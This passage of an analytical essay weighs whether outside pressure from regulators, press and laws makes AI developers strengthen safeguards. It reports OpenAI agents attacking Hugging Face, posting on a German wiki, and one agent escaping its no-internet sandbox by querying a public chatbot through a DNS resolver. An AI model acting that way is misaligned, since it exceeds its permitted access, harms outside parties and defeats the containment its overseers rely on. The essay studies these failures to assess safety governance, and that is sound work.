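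This case is convincing about who operates the safeguards, but less convincing about why a company pays for them. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and a rival could save that money by not monitoring. Outside pressure can therefore reduce risk by giving a company a reason to pay for safeguards. Take the earlier example in which a company's engineers catch 70% of flaws and an uncorrected flaw ends in loss of control 10% of the time. With no outside correction, the risk is 3%. If fear of regulators leads the company to spend more on safety and catch 80%, the risk falls to 2%, even though no outsider has found a flaw. Fear could also raise the risk, for instance if managers discourage staff from writing down doubts that a prosecutor might later read.

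The laboratory objection also applies mainly to the adversarial form of losing control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not prevent the gradual form, because no laboratory decides how much work the state and the rest of the economy hand over to AI. Correction would have to come from outside AI companies, and it may get harder with time. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages.

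### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that control has to be settled quickly or in laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies need longer to build reliable products, and their customers need longer still to reorganise around them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. A similar delay would give regulators, courts and insurers time to learn from small failures.

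Narayanan and Kapoor also want to limit what each system can reach, monitor it, and build in ways to stop it, so that safety doesn't depend on giving a model the right goals. OpenAI's repairs after its agents attacked Hugging Face fit this advice well. The company isolated risky programs more strictly, removed vulnerable services that different programs had shared, and cut back standing permissions, all of which are ordinary computer security measures.

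Self-driving cars offer an example of normal institutions correcting a developer. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Three weeks later California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business the following year. The department could suspend the permits only because it had accurate information and because Cruise needed permits to operate driverless cars.

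If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, losing control of AI is unlikely, so a loss of outside correction does less harm. But their view also makes premise 3 more plausible, because institutions would have time to correct mistakes. Those institutions would still need to find out what had gone wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting the free press and gathering better evidence of AI's failures. A badly degraded information ecosystem would therefore undermine their case for optimism too.

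Their account applies least well where developers use AI for their own research. OpenAI was still testing the agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face, so customers' caution gave no protection, and no outside institution had a say.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026, OpenAI took several steps that no law required. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

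OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company's framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not mention outside pressure, but that is weak evidence that pressure played no part, because few companies would admit that bad publicity had forced them to stop.

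The timing is more informative. Some staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but OpenAI stopped the tests only after its agents had harmed another company and that company had said so publicly. The publicity may have prompted OpenAI to stop, but the harm alone might have been enough, and the people who could stop the tests may not have known about the earlier signs.

The second pause followed a smaller breach. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the network addresses of websites. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI disclosed the breach five days later and said it was again pausing training of its most advanced models.

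Accounts differ on when this pause began. Condon puts the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' behaviour on US government websites, which would make publicity a plausible cause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's dates are more likely to be right, because Kahn quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that work with the models "remains stopped", which suggests it had stopped some time before. If so, news of the breach cannot have caused the pause, because nobody outside the company knew about the breach by then.

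The scandal over Hugging Face could still have made OpenAI quicker to react. In June the company apparently discovered its agents posting on a German wiki, but it let other tests continue. Three months later it halted its most important work after a single agent questioned a chatbot. But by then OpenAI also had better monitoring and stronger models, and it had recently seen how badly such a breach could end. Any of these would have made it more careful.

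The rules that followed dealt with the technical weakness. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains its models in environments with no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared during the September pause, went further, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence as used in aviation, but OpenAI called that an aspiration.

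These are company policies, so the companies can change them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. They did so publicly, which counts against any simple version of premise 3.

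Outside pressure had a clearer effect on what OpenAI disclosed. The company confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had the story, and published its disclosure procedure less than two weeks later. Given that timing, the journalists and researchers who had found the posts probably prompted both steps. Disclosure doesn't make a system safer by itself, but other outsiders need to know about a problem before they can correct it.

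### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed safety commitments at the White House. Duball describes them as a four-point plan within a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

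The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies then accepted. By 31 December, each company has to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

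Neither deadline had arrived when Stan's article appeared on 6 December. The government had done some of its part, since its AI task force had formally adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

Outside pressure probably helped bring about the accord. Condon reports that Trump considered fears about AI overblown, so he had little reason of his own to gather the companies for a safety agreement. By then, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown, and they may have wanted commitments that would restrain their competitors. A voluntary agreement could also help the industry argue that a law is unnecessary.

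The promised auditors could matter most at companies such as SpaceX and Nvidia, which are not on METR's list of company reviews. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor and showing it very little.

### What the laws require

| Measure | Legally binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | No | Both over, after two weeks and 11 days |
| OpenAI's rule against live internet access during frontier training | No | In effect, according to the company |
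| White House accord | No | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Union's AI Act | Yes | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and powers to enforce them since August 2026 |
| Bills in the US Congress | Not unless they pass | No comprehensive federal law |

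California's law carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, meaning events that would kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. They must also regularly send the state assessments of the risk from their internal use of models, where the incidents of 2026 began. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for the published disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage these risks, so a company that admitted to doing very little might still comply.

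Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Mission Local adds that dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model can also count, but not during an evaluation. At an August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, a state official told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold". The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Even a reportable incident might have stayed out of the news because, as KQED points out, reporting an incident to the state does not mean the public is told.

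Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the earlier one, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits. A yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that built up between May and July, although a company expecting an audit might have watched its tests more closely.

The clearest result of these laws so far is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union. OpenAI would have had little reason to write it without the laws. Yet the company says that its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation, and that the new document applies parts of it to specific legal duties. The laws made OpenAI describe its safeguards, but it is harder to tell whether they improved any.

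SB 53 may do more by letting the state enforce the frameworks that developers publish, though only until a developer rewrites its framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Their new position will burden the company only if they support specific new duties.

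New York's RAISE Act will cut the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours and create a state office to oversee developers. The European Union has the strongest powers. The European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a dangerous model off the European market. This threat is weaker for a model that a company uses only in its own research and doesn't sell.

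The proposals before the US Congress range from Blumenthal's proposal for independent audits to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on development. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House, wants a national institute to regulate reinforcement learning. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded important records from OpenAI with little success. Someone can accept a new fact about AI and still see no reason to support a particular law. Khanna, for example, was among eight Californians in Congress who urged the governor in 2024 to reject SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". After the attack on Hugging Face, he said he did not regret opposing the bill, because he thought federal regulation would be better.

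### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 repeated a sequence of events engineers had already seen. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, a valve had stuck open, and operators had misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake could uncover a reactor's core, and asked for new instructions for operators. The instructions never reached Three Mile Island. Insiders had the knowledge they needed, much as some of OpenAI's staff did in May 2026, but it did not prevent the accident.

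The accident drew national attention. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission temporarily shut down other reactors of the same design, stopped issuing operating licences for months, and ordered changes to equipment, training and control rooms. Within the year, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from mistakes. The number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell by more than half during the 1980s. Safety regulation wasn't the only reason for the fall, since owners also lose money whenever a plant shuts down.

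The institute kept most of its inspections secret. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how it graded each plant and revealed the grades to the industry's chief executives at closed meetings, where a bad grade was embarrassing. The executives took the grades seriously because they believed another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. Public pressure created this system, which did not require the public to understand how a plant works.

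Embarrassment was not always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the government regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then denounced the plant's management to the owner's board, and the chief executive soon left. Rees concludes that self-regulation worked partly because the regulator could shut plants down.

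In the Soviet Union, by contrast, the designers of the type of reactor used at Chernobyl knew about a fault but did not correct it. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had shown in 1983 that lowering the control rods, which should reduce a reactor's power, could briefly raise it. The designers modified the remaining reactors only after one exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 and radiation detected in Sweden made the accident impossible to hide. But the explosion alone would have given them a strong reason to act, so neither this case nor Three Mile Island shows how much effect publicity had apart from the accident itself.

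In the White House accord, as in the American nuclear industry's response, companies promised to let outsiders inspect them. But no US regulator can shut down a training run as the nuclear regulator could shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by telling one another about a faulty valve. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company that explains how its model escaped its restrictions may also show rivals how it trains its models.

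### What evidence would settle the question

The most direct test of premise 3 would compare failures that became public with similar ones that stayed private. If developers repaired both equally quickly and well, outside pressure would look unimportant. Researchers can't easily make this comparison because they seldom hear about the private failures. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, but each entry relies on a media article, so all the incidents had become public. The study classifies the responses reported in those articles, from lawsuits and restrictions to denials, but does not check whether organisations did what they had announced or whether doing so reduced any harm.

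The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September could partly fill this gap. An auditor with access to the company's records could check how quickly staff fixed each problem while it was still secret, and compare that with the response to the attack on Hugging Face. The auditor would have to allow for the greater damage that attack did, which is a reason to respond faster whether or not anyone is watching.

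Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below a law's threshold. The heavier duties in SB 53, for example, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But so few companies build frontier models that even a large difference between the two groups could be a coincidence. Comparing the number of incidents before and after a law takes effect could also mislead, because companies that look harder and disclose more will seem to have more accidents. Kahn notes that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents since July, and some of these were found because people had started searching.

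It would also help to see what companies do when attention moves elsewhere. If OpenAI quietly cut its monitoring after a year without bad news, that would suggest publicity had been the reason for it. If OpenAI kept the monitoring, it might have come to value it for its own sake, or it might still fear the next scandal.

So far, there is good evidence that outsiders can force a developer to disclose more, and reasonable evidence that they can extract promises. The evidence that they have improved safeguards is mostly that the improvements came after the pressure. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack could have provided more evidence, but Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since opened his own investigation, and his office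 can demand documents. Messages from June and July might show whether anyone at OpenAI had asked for a pause before the public knew, and what answer they got.
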